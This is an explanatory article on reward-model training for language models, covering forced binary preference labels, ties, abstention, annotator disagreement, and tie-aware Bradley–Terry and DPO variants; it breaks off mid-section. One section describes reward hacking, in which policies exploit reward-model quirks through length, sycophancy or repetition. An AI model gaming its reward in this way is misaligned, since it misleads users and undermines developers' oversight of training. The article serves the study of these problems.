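# Should reward models output ties, abstentions and uncertainty rather than forced binary choices?

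## How reward models are trained and where the forced choice comes in

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares a language model's answers, and its outputs are used to train that language model. Developers need one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the family of methods that turns such comparisons into a training signal. It became famous with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

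The comparisons usually end in one of two verdicts, "A is better" or "B is better". A comparison is a forced choice if the judge cannot give any other verdict. Suppose a beginner asks which programming language to learn first. Answer A recommends Python because its code is easy to read. Answer B recommends JavaScript because it runs in every web browser and the beginner can see results at once. Both answers are sound, but the judge has to pick one, so the training data will contain a winner and a loser.

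### The training loop

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy, which defines a probability distribution over possible answers to any prompt. Much of the later work follows the three-step recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models.

1. People wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. The result was the starting policy.
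2. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs (six pairs from four answers, 36 from nine) and trained a reward model to predict the preferred answer in each pair. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The policy wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model gave each answer a score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy so that high-scoring answers became more probable.

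In the third step, the reward model replaces the labelers and scores answers that none of them has seen, so the policy learns whatever the reward model picked up from their comparisons, including accidental patterns. The labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In more than a quarter of cases, then, two people who had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions chose differently, and a binary label does not record this disagreement.

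### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual reward model is itself a language model whose last layer developers have replaced, so that it gives out a single number, a scalar score r, for a prompt together with an answer. Labelers supply no such numbers, only winners. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which suits the ranking of sports teams just as well, links the two:

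P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the Python answer scores 2 and the JavaScript answer scores 1, the reward margin (the difference between the two scores) is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a labeler prefers Python. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference. A margin of 3 gives 0.95 and a margin of 0 gives 0.5.

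Training works backwards from the labels to the scores. For each pair the reward model incurs a loss of

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

and training changes its parameters so as to make the average loss small. With a margin of 1 in favour of the chosen answer the loss is 0.31; with no margin it is 0.69; with a margin of 1 in the wrong direction it is 1.31. The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero, and so a single comparison that Python won will always pull the two scores further apart. Only comparisons with the opposite result pull them back. If 73 of 100 labelers chose Python, the total loss would be smallest at a margin of about 1, and if the labelers split evenly it would be smallest at a margin of 0.

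In practice, a typical dataset compares any two answers only once, not 100 times, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*. The correction has to come from other pairs that the reward model treats as similar, such as answers to other beginners' questions where other labelers chose JavaScript. Whether enough of these pairs exist depends on luck and the size of the dataset.

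Sun and colleagues also doubt that the exact probabilities matter. They argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly to improve a policy, so any transformation of the true scores that preserves their order will do, however wrong the implied probabilities are. They also assume that labelers err more often the closer two answers are in quality, down to a coin flip when the answers are nearly equal. On this view, forced labels on close pairs are mostly noise, and the model learns mainly from pairs with a clear winner. The argument presupposes that a correct order exists. Their formal condition requires the learned and true score differences to have the same sign for any two distinct answers, which no reward model can satisfy when the true scores are equal.

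### Judges that answer in words

An LLM judge is a language model that reads the prompt and the answers and gives its verdict in text, often after some written reasoning. Developers use these judges for evaluation and, increasingly, as reward models. The technique does not require a binary choice. For example, Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench that allows three verdicts: A, B, and C for a tie.

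Because human comparisons are expensive, many developers use LLM judges instead of conventional reward models to produce preference data, though Lambert reports that the judges tend to score lower than conventional reward models on benchmarks.

### Reward hacking and the penalty for drift

A policy trained only to maximize reward will eventually find answers that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking, and it means that the policy gains high reward through errors in the reward model rather than through better answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can observe, and the proxy used in training. The gap is small at first because the policy still writes answers like those the reward model was trained on. Strong optimization then pushes the policy toward kinds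 of answers that were rare in that training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. Length is the standard example, and sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement at the expense of truth, is another.

Lambert recounts an experiment in which Anthropic researchers measured this effect. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. The policy was by then exploiting quirks of the reward model it was trained against. Lambert also lists outright failures, in which policies repeat the same text, switch languages, or set out readable mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer.

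The usual defence is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy, and the coefficient β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, where the reward model is more or less reliable. A small β lets the policy move further to gain reward, either by producing better responses or by exploiting errors in the reward model. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit those errors but does not correct them.

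### From scores to updates: GRPO and DPO

Training still needs a rule that turns scores into changes of the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the policy write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer receives an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

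If four answers score 3, 2, 1 and 0, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12, so the advantages are roughly 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less probable, in proportion to their advantages. The original experiments used groups of 64 answers and a β of 0.04. When all the scores in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) sets out.

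Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective with the drift penalty and solved it for the best possible policy. That solution ties the reward of an answer to the policy itself:

reward = β × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting policy's probability of it) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

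The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term that depends only on the prompt cancels. This leaves an implicit reward, which measures how much more probable the policy has made an answer than it was at the start. Rafailov and colleagues put this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trained the policy directly on the comparisons.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has already doubled the probability of the Python answer and halved that of the JavaScript answer. The implicit margin is then 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the formula gives Python a probability of only 0.53 of winning. If Python is labeled the winner, the loss is still close to its starting value, and training keeps raising the probability of one sound answer and lowering that of the other.

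### Four places where a choice can be forced

"Forced choice" may refer to the label a person gives, the loss used to train the reward model, the reward model's output, or how the optimizer uses that output. Allowing ties, abstentions or uncertainty at one stage does not guarantee that the next stage will allow them.

Whether a labeler can report a tie depends on the rating scale. A five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" has a tie in the middle. Lambert points out that a scale with an even number of points, such as the eight-point scale in some early work on chatbots, removes that option. Christiano, Leike and colleagues let labelers decline to pick a winner as early as 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips, and labelers could also answer that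 two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them.

The standard loss takes one chosen answer and one rejected answer, so it has no place for ties or for judgements that two answers can't be compared. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce even graded labels to a single winner before training. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a win for each clip, which pulls the margin between the clips towards zero. They dropped the pairs that people could not compare, so the reward model's training data did not include them. They note in a footnote that ties are still useful for training the reward model if they are not too common.

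Training can force a judge to pick a winner even when its prompt allows a tie. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common scheme, in which every training pair is labeled A or B and the judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. A verdict of "tie" therefore always earns 0, while a guess between two equally good answers earns 0.5 on average, so the judge learns to guess.

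Finally, the optimizer can turn a near-tie into a decision. DPO raises the probability of one answer in each pair and lowers that of the other. GRPO reinforces an answer only if it scores above the group's average, and *GRRM* (2026), a study of reward models for machine translation, concludes that any mistake in ranking the answers therefore pushes the policy in the wrong direction. If the Python answer scores slightly above the JavaScript answer for no good reason, GRPO still trains the policy on that difference.

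### What a probability of 0.5 leaves out

A scalar reward model can give two answers the same score, and the Bradley–Terry formula then yields a probability of exactly 0.5. That probability does not show why the scores are equal. The answers may be equally good, or good in ways that are hard to compare. People may disagree about which is better, or the reward model may have learned nothing about questions of this kind.

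Part of the difficulty is that the Bradley–Terry formula represents only one kind of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, distinguishes randomness in the labels, which no amount of data removes, from epistemic uncertainty, the reward model's lack of knowledge. The Bradley–Terry model assigns all the randomness to the label and treats the underlying reward as fixed. A probability of 0.5 therefore means that labels would split evenly if the two scores were right, and a single score doesn't show how uncertain the model is about that score. The score can also hide plain differences in quality. Wang and colleagues observe that a flawed reward model may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

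The main argument for letting reward models answer "equal", "incomparable" or "unsure", as well as "A" or "B", is that a forced verdict on the Python and JavaScript answers creates a difference where there may be none. The policy then learns from that difference and from whatever incidental feature, such as length or tone, decided the verdict. The main argument against is that a policy improves only through differences between answers, so a reward model that gets the order right on average may improve it more than one that often declines to choose.

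## Four reasons for not choosing: equality, incomparability, ignorance and disagreement

A judge may have any of four reasons for not choosing between the Python answer and the JavaScript answer, and a training system should respond differently to each.

The answers may be equally good. Suppose the beginner only needs a language with plenty of free tutorials, and both answers recommend one. The judge would be content with either, and any small improvement to one, such as a link to a good tutorial, would make the judge prefer it. Without such an improvement, training should give the two answers the same score.

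The answers may instead be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal either. Readable code and quick results in the browser are different kinds of advantage, and the judge may have no way to weigh one against the other. Philosophers distinguish incomparability from equality by checking whether a small improvement to one option would make it the better of the two. Here the link improves the Python answer, but the judge still can't rank it against the JavaScript answer. Training should leave such a pair unordered, without pushing their scores apart or pulling them together.

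The judge may not know which answer is better. If beginners who start with Python are much more likely to be programming a year later, for example, one answer is better and evidence could show which. The judge may be a labeler who has never written a program, or a reward model with epistemic uncertainty because it has seen few questions of this kind. Either way, the system should gather more information, for instance by asking a better-informed judge, and give the verdict little weight until then.

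People may also disagree. A future data analyst wants the Python answer, a future web designer wants the JavaScript answer, and each would make the same choice next month. Their individual preferences are clear, but the group as a whole has no winner. The system should represent both sides by learning which users want which answer, asking about the beginner's plans, or covering both options in one reply.

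### Why one neutral label misleads

Suppose labelers get one extra button, "neither", and the developer counts each press as half a win for each answer, as Christiano and colleagues did with ties. The reward model then learns to score the two answers about equally, which is correct if they are equally good.

If the answers are incomparable, equal scores imply that the Python answer with the link beats the JavaScript answer, which no labeler claimed. If the labelers did not know which answer was better, the reward model treats the answers as equal when one may be far better, and nothing marks the pair for review. If the public is divided, the zero margin implies that users are indifferent, although each user would be well served by one answer and badly served by the other. The developer could discard every pair marked "neither", but would then also lose the information that some answers are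 equally good.

Chatbot leaderboards already have this problem. In "arenas", members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and either pick the better answer or declare a draw. The usual rating systems, like those in chess, treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three datasets with about 160,000 comparisons, of which 30–40% were draws. Four rating systems processed the comparisons in order, predicting each result before updating the ratings. Skipping the updates for draws raised accuracy by between 0.5% and 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

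Draws depended more on the question than on how close the two models' ratings were, which hardly mattered. In a sample of 3,000 battles, draws were 37% more likely when GPT-4.1 had rated the question as very easy, and 35% more likely when it had rated the question as highly objective. The gains in accuracy are small, and the study is about ranking models, not training them. Still, many of those draws may have been real ties between two answers, and the rating systems' error was to treat them as evidence that the two models were equally good.

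People also give verdicts when they have no view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a 1964 study in which people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They would leave out or downweight such "non-attitudes", ask better questions where people construct preferences on the spot, repair the questionnaire where it is at fault, and keep genuine preferences as training data, including those that conflict. When they removed the least consistent annotators in experiments on two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but it doesn't establish that the remaining annotators' verdicts were more accurate.

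### What forced labels reveal

A forced choice allows only A or B, so all four reasons for not choosing are recorded as one or the other. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out how much anyone can recover from the labels afterwards.

In their model, each annotator has a stable type that represents their lasting traits, such as values, taste in style and how they read the instructions. When comparing A and B, the annotator forms a hidden response of +1 (A is better), −1 (B is better) or 0 (anything else, including a tie, refusal, abstention or incomparability). This response can vary between occasions, with probabilities that depend on the annotator's type. If the interface forces a choice, an annotator whose hidden response is 0 picks A or B with equal probability.

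For each type, let m be the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, and let a be the probability of 0. Three numbers then describe how a population responds to one comparison:

- μ is the average of m over all annotators, or the average direction of preference. It runs from −1, if everyone always favours B, to 1, if everyone always favours A.
- τ is the variance of m between annotators, or persistent disagreement. It is 0 if all annotators have the same tendencies and 1 if half always choose A and half always choose B.
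- α is the average of a, or the share of non-binary responses.

Under forced choice the coin tosses cancel out on average, and the expected share of A labels is

(1 + μ) / 2.

Neither τ nor α appears in this expression. With enough labels a developer can therefore estimate μ as precisely as they like and still not know the other two. The theorem of Saravanan and colleagues describes exactly how much stays open. For a given μ, the labels are compatible with every combination of α and τ that satisfies

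0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The limit on α holds because zero responses have no direction. If they make up a share α of all responses, the rest can produce an average direction of at most 1 − α. The limit on τ comes from the variance of m, which is the average of m² minus μ². Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is at most |m|, which is at most 1 − a. The average of m² is therefore at most 1 − α, and subtracting μ² gives the bound. The proof also constructs a population for every point in the region, so no statistical method could shrink the region.

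Suppose that 70% of forced labels favour the Python answer, so that μ is 0.4. Very different populations could have produced them:

- Every annotator wavers and chooses Python 70% of the time (τ = 0, α = 0).
- 70% of annotators always choose Python and 30% always choose JavaScript (τ = 0.84, α = 0).
- 40% always choose Python, and the other 60% have no verdict and toss a coin (τ = 0.24, α = 0.6).

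Saravanan and colleagues simulated 143 populations with μ = 0.4, spread over the whole region, and drew 100,000 forced labels from each. The share of A labels was nearly the same in every population. The ambiguity disappears only if the labels are unanimous, because at μ = 1 or μ = −1 both α and τ must be 0.

### Three populations that produce the same coin flips

Forced labels are most ambiguous when they split evenly and μ is 0. The even split could come from pure noise, where every annotator leans neither way and picks an answer on a passing impression; from a split population, where half the annotators always choose Python and half always choose JavaScript; or from forced ties, where nobody has a verdict and everyone tosses a coin.

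| Population | τ | α | Forced labels | Same annotator, asked twice | "Abstain" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0 | 0 | 50% A, 50% B | Labels differ half the time | 50% A, 50% B |
| Split | 1 | 0 | 50% A, 50% B | Labels never differ | 50% A, 50% B |
| Forced tie | 0 | 1 | 50% A, 50% B | Labels differ half the time | Everyone abstains |

A Bradley–Terry reward model would learn a margin of 0 from each of the three populations. More forced labels would not help, because the three populations generate identically distributed data. For any test that uses only these labels to tell noise from a split, the chance of wrongly reporting a split and the chance of wrongly reporting noise add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A developer who would average out noise but personalize for a split cannot tell from these labels which to do.

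This result matters to developers who would act differently depending on the reason for a 50/50 split, but it is a weaker objection to forced choice than it may seem. Whether the split comes from noise or equality, the two responses should get equal scores, and forced labels produce those on average. A developer who just wants to know which way a population leans needs only μ.

Even μ is a limited average, since it records how often people favor one option but not how strongly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that when users differ, anonymous comparisons cannot reveal their average reward.

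Earlier work had reached parts of this result in other ways. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) defines the information that comparisons encode as the probability, for each prompt and pair of answers, that one answer is preferable to the other. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, showed that groups of annotators with opposite preferences can stay hidden even when all comparisons are considered together. They assume that annotators score answers by weighing features such as relevance and style. If half the annotators use exactly the opposite weights from the other half, their preferences cancel and every pair of answers splits 50/50. Their remedy is to have each user pick the best of three answers, which reveals how tastes are distributed if the answers are varied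 enough. They call these preferences "ternary", but the third option is another answer, not a tie.

An example from *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows why a third answer helps. Suppose the third answer recommends Scratch, a visual language for children. In one population, all six rankings of the three answers are equally common. In another, half the people rank Python first, JavaScript second and Scratch last, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pairwise vote is a 50/50 split in both populations. But if people vote for a single favourite, each answer gets a third of the votes in the first population, while in the second Python and Scratch get half each and JavaScript gets none.

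Ouaguenouni and colleagues also identify conditions under which pairwise votes are enough. One is that all rankings come from a single shared set of scores, as in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. Another is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a common line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. A developer with good reason to believe that one of these conditions holds doesn't need the richer labels. However, assuming a shared set of scores rules out opposed camps.

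### Asking twice and allowing abstention

Putting the same question to the same annotator again reveals τ. Two labels from one person share that person's lasting tendencies, while two labels from different people do not. In the model, two different annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and one annotator contradicts their own earlier label with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. The gap between the two rates is

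τ / 2.

In the population where 70% always choose Python and 30% always choose JavaScript, two random annotators disagree 42% of the time, but nobody ever contradicts themselves, so the gap is 0.42 and τ is 0.84. If instead every annotator has a 70% chance of choosing Python each time, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, and τ is 0.

Real annotators do not always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions and repeated the task three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. These figures are not enough to calculate τ, because no one else judged the same pairs. A developer also cannot take the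 missing rate of disagreement between annotators from another dataset. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another in 27.4% of cases, but these ten people failed to repeat their own choice in 32.0%, so subtracting the second rate from the first would give a negative τ.

The method also assumes that the second response is independent of the first, apart from the annotator's lasting tendencies. An annotator who remembers their earlier choice and repeats it to seem consistent looks like one with a firm preference, which makes the estimate of τ too high.

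To find α, a developer can add an "abstain" option and count how many people use it. The share of A verdicts minus the share of B verdicts still gives μ. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically changed the distribution of answers, which suggests that many people would use the option.

It takes both measures to determine all three quantities. As the table shows, repeated questions alone don't separate noise from forced ties, and an abstain option alone doesn't separate noise from a split. Saravanan and colleagues suggest keeping anonymous forced choices as the main source of data and collecting the more expensive repeated labels on a smaller subset for calibration.

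### A simulated test of what to do next

Saravanan and colleagues then tested whether the extra labels lead to the right decision about a comparison. They allowed three actions: "denoise" (treat disagreement as random error and average it out), "personalize" (preserve it as a difference between people), and "query" (gather richer feedback or abstain). Their rule was to query if the estimate of α exceeded 0.15, personalize if only the estimate of τ did, and otherwise denoise.

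They simulated 360 comparisons, 120 for each action. The true values of τ and α were both 0.02 where denoising was right, 0.35 and 0.02 where personalizing was right, and 0.02 and 0.35 where querying was right. All three groups had the same set of values for μ, so their forced labels looked alike. Each comparison received 512 forced labels, between 2 and 64 pairs of repeated labels, and the same number of labels with an abstain option. They ran the simulation 250 times.

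With forced labels alone, the researchers always chose to denoise, which was right for a third of the comparisons. When they added repeated labels, they could identify the comparisons that called for personalizing but missed those that called for querying. With the abstain option instead of repeated labels, they found the comparisons that called for querying but not the ones that called for personalizing. They reliably chose the right action for all three kinds of comparison only when they had both repeated labels and the abstain option.

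Much of this follows from the design. The rule for repeated labels could never output "query" and the rule for abstentions could never output "personalize", so neither could be right more than two thirds of the time. The simulation confirms that the algebra works and that the estimates become usable with moderate amounts of data, but it doesn't test whether people behave as the model assumes.

The amounts of data are moderate for a simulation but large in practice. With 16 repeated pairs per comparison, the standard error of the estimated τ is about 0.25, and with 64 it is still about 0.12, while the true values in the test lie only 0.13 or 0.20 from the threshold. For a 95% guarantee of the right action on all 360 comparisons, the paper's formulas require, for each comparison, roughly 80,000 forced labels, 20,000 repeated pairs and 1,300 labels with an abstain option. These are worst-case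 figures, and far fewer would normally be enough. But developers usually have only one label per pair, so they would have to pool similar comparisons, and the theorems do not cover the errors that pooling introduces.

### What the model leaves open

Even with both kinds of extra label, α does not separate the reasons for not choosing, because it is the total share of ties, refusals, abstentions and incomparable pairs. If 40% of annotators abstain on the Python and JavaScript answers, those 40% may all find the answers equal, or they may all find them incomparable. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate options for "tie" and "incomparable" would reveal the two shares, provided annotators use the options as intended. Ignorance would need its own option. No set of options for annotators can measure the reward model's own epistemic uncertainty, which depends on what it has learned from their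 labels.

A high τ is also ambiguous. It shows that annotators' differences persist, but not that they come from different values. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator may read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would answer consistently when asked twice, and the remedy would be clearer instructions rather than personalization.

The assumption most favourable to forced choice is the fair coin. Undecided people may well lean toward the first answer, the longer one or the more confident one. Let λ be the probability that an undecided annotator picks A. The average forced label, counting A as +1 and B as −1, is then

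μ + (2λ − 1) × α,

which equals μ only if λ is one half or nobody is undecided. Suppose that no annotator prefers either answer, but that the Python answer is longer and undecided annotators pick the longer answer 70% of the time. Then 70% of the labels favour Python, exactly as in the earlier example, although μ is now 0. If the developer doesn't know λ, forced labels no longer determine even the average direction of preference. Showing the answers in random order removes a bias toward the first position, but a bias toward length remains, and the reward model learns it as if it were a preference.

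## Ties: models that give "equally good" a probability

A developer who gives labelers a tie option then has to train on the ties, which the Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent. Rao and Kupper extended the formula to cover ties in 1967, and Davidson published another extension in 1970. Since 2024, researchers have used both in training language models. Each extension adds a single parameter, ν, which sets how common ties are.

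### A threshold of perception

One can read the Bradley–Terry model as describing a judge with imperfect perception. The true margin between two answers is d = r_A − r_B, but the judge perceives d plus a random error and picks A if the sum is positive. If the errors follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), the judge picks A with probability σ(d).

Rao and Kupper observed that some judges cannot tell a small difference from none. In their model the judge picks A only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α, picks B only if it falls below −α, and otherwise declares a tie:

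P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins), where α = ln ν.

With ν = 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Equally good answers tie with probability (ν − 1) / (ν + 1), so they tie half the time when ν = 3, which gives a threshold of about 1.10. If the Python answer then scores 1 higher than the JavaScript answer, it wins with probability σ(−0.10) = 0.48, loses with probability σ(−2.10) = 0.11 and ties with probability 0.42 (these add up to 1.01 because of rounding).

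### Keeping the odds

The threshold makes Python 4.35 times as likely to win as to lose, up from e^d = 2.72 times under Bradley–Terry. This breaks Luce's choice axiom, a principle from the psychology of choice under which the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen depends only on their strengths. Here, an answer's strength is λ = e^r.

Davidson kept the axiom and added one requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product). The geometric mean is high when both answers have a fair chance and low when one of them dominates. The formulas follow in two steps. The axiom makes the win probabilities kλ_A and kλ_B for some number k, and the added requirement makes the tie probability 2νk√(λ_A λ_B). The three must add up to 1, which fixes k. In terms of the margin,

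P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) × P(A wins)

P(B wins) = e^(−d) × P(A wins).

Here ν = 0 gives Bradley–Terry, and equally good answers tie with probability ν / (1 + ν). When ν = 1, that probability is one half, and the model is equivalent to a judge who makes two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons, each at half the true margin, and names a winner only if they agree. At a margin of 1, each comparison favours Python with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. Both favour Python with probability 0.39, both favour JavaScript with probability 0.14, and they disagree, giving a tie, with probability 0.47.

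| Margin | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bradley–Terry | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| 0 | Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 | Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Bradley–Terry | 0.73 | – | 0.27 |
| 1 | Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 1 | Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Bradley–Terry | 0.95 | – | 0.05 |
| 3 | Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
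| 3 | Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Both models make the chance of a tie depend only on the margin. The arena data of Tang and colleagues fit this badly, since ties there depended more on the question than on the gap between the two chatbots' ratings. This suggests that a single ν for all prompts is too coarse. It doesn't refute either formula, because a gap between two chatbots' ratings is not a margin between two particular answers.

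### How a tie moves the scores

Training adjusts the scores to raise the probability of each recorded verdict, and the size of the adjustment depends on the current margin, d. When A wins, the adjustment is proportional to σ(−d) under Bradley–Terry and σ(α − d) under Rao–Kupper, which are 0.27 and 0.52 at a margin of 1. The Rao–Kupper adjustment is larger because a win at that margin is less likely when the judge can also declare a tie.

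A tie under Rao–Kupper pushes with a force of

σ(α − d) − σ(α + d),

which is zero when the scores are equal. At a margin of 1 it is −0.37 and at a margin of −1 it is +0.37, so in both cases the tie pulls the scores together. Davidson's ties do the same more gently, with a force of −0.12 at a margin of 1.

Ordinary DPO has no such pull. It pushes two equally good answers apart with a force of 0.5 even when their margin is zero, as it should be. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with the Rao–Kupper one and points out that this version makes no update to a tied pair whose margin is zero.

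The pull acts only on tied pairs, so it doesn't limit the margins on pairs with a winner. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a reward model for generated video, trained with a Bradley–Terry-with-ties loss. The data included 30,000 pairs of videos from the same generator, which were often close in quality, and 12,000 pairs of a real video and a generated one. The loss kept rewarding larger margins on the easy real-versus-generated pairs, and the model produced them by picking up superficial artifacts that give generated video away. It then became less sensitive to fine differences between videos from the same generator. To fix this, the researchers changed the training so that an easy pair stops contributing once its margin exceeds the running average margin on close pairs.

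### What happens to the margins when nobody records ties

Suppose that judges do perceive ties but the interface makes them choose, and that they then toss a fair coin. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what an ordinary reward model learns from such labels if the judges follow the Rao–Kupper model. Even with unlimited data, the learned margin is not d but

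d + ln[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))].

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so forced ties shrink every margin. The reduction never exceeds ln[(1 + ν²) / 2ν], which is 0.51 for ν = 3 and 0.96 for ν = 5. These limits are large compared with typical margins. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work with ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, in which 83.6% of pairs had average margins between −0.6 and 2.94.

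A developer who does collect ties but counts each one as half a win for both answers gets the same shrinkage, because half a win each is what the coin toss gives on average. The alternative is to throw the ties away and fit Bradley–Terry to the remaining wins and losses. What that does depends on how people tie. The following table shows the margin that an ordinary reward model would learn if the true margin were 1:

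| Treatment of ties | Rao–Kupper judges, ν = 3 | Davidson judges, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, or half a win each | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Discarded | 1.47 | 1.00 |

If judges follow the Davidson model, discarding ties does not distort the margins, because the choice axiom guarantees that the remaining wins and losses stand in the Bradley–Terry ratio. If they follow the Rao–Kupper model, discarding ties exaggerates the margins, because the answers that clear the threshold for a win look stronger than they are.

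None of these errors changes which answer scores higher, so they would be harmless if, as Sun and colleagues hold, a reward model only has to get the order right. Some are harmless even if the size of the margins matters. For example, forced choices by Davidson judges with ν = 1 halve every margin, and halving all rewards has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the drift penalty β, which developers tune anyway. But if ties are more common on easy questions than on hard ones, the margins on easy questions shrink more, and no single value of β can correct for that.

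Liu and colleagues first tested their correction in a simulation with known true rewards. The tie-aware reward model estimated margins more accurately than the ordinary one, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. They then assumed that HH-RLHF contains hidden ties and removed the estimated shrinkage during DPO training. With ν = 5, the accuracy of a 160-million-parameter model in predicting held-out preferences rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. A 2.8-billion-parameter model beat its plain DPO counterpart in 55.8% of the comparisons that Llama 3 decided and 53.7% of those that Qwen2 decided.

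Liu and colleagues had no human data with explicit ties, so they asked the same two language models whether the answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama 3 said yes for 847 pairs and Qwen2 for 3,553, out of more than 160,000. Tie-aware training did better against plain DPO as the share of ties in the training set rose, and clearly won when every pair was a tie. Plain DPO was easy to beat in that case because it was learning only from pairs that the labeling model had labeled equally good. Liu and colleagues name the lack of human-labeled ties as the main limitation of their work.

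### Adding ties to DPO

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, compared ordinary DPO with two variants, one using the Rao–Kupper formula and one using Davidson's, all trained on the same data. They set ν to 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson, assuming that equally good answers tie half the time.

For translation, a language model wrote 32 English versions of each Chinese sentence, and an automatic quality metric called BLEURT scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring versions formed a clear pair, and the two non-identical versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When the training method needed a winner for a tied pair, the version with the slightly higher score was used. A smaller French–English dataset was built the same way. Half the pairs in each dataset were ties.

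For summarization, the researchers used an existing dataset in which people had picked a winner from every pair of summaries. They trained a model on the whole dataset with DPO, then labeled the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15.3% of the data. These ties are less trustworthy than the translation ones, because a small margin may mean either that two summaries are equally good or that the model hasn't learned the difference.

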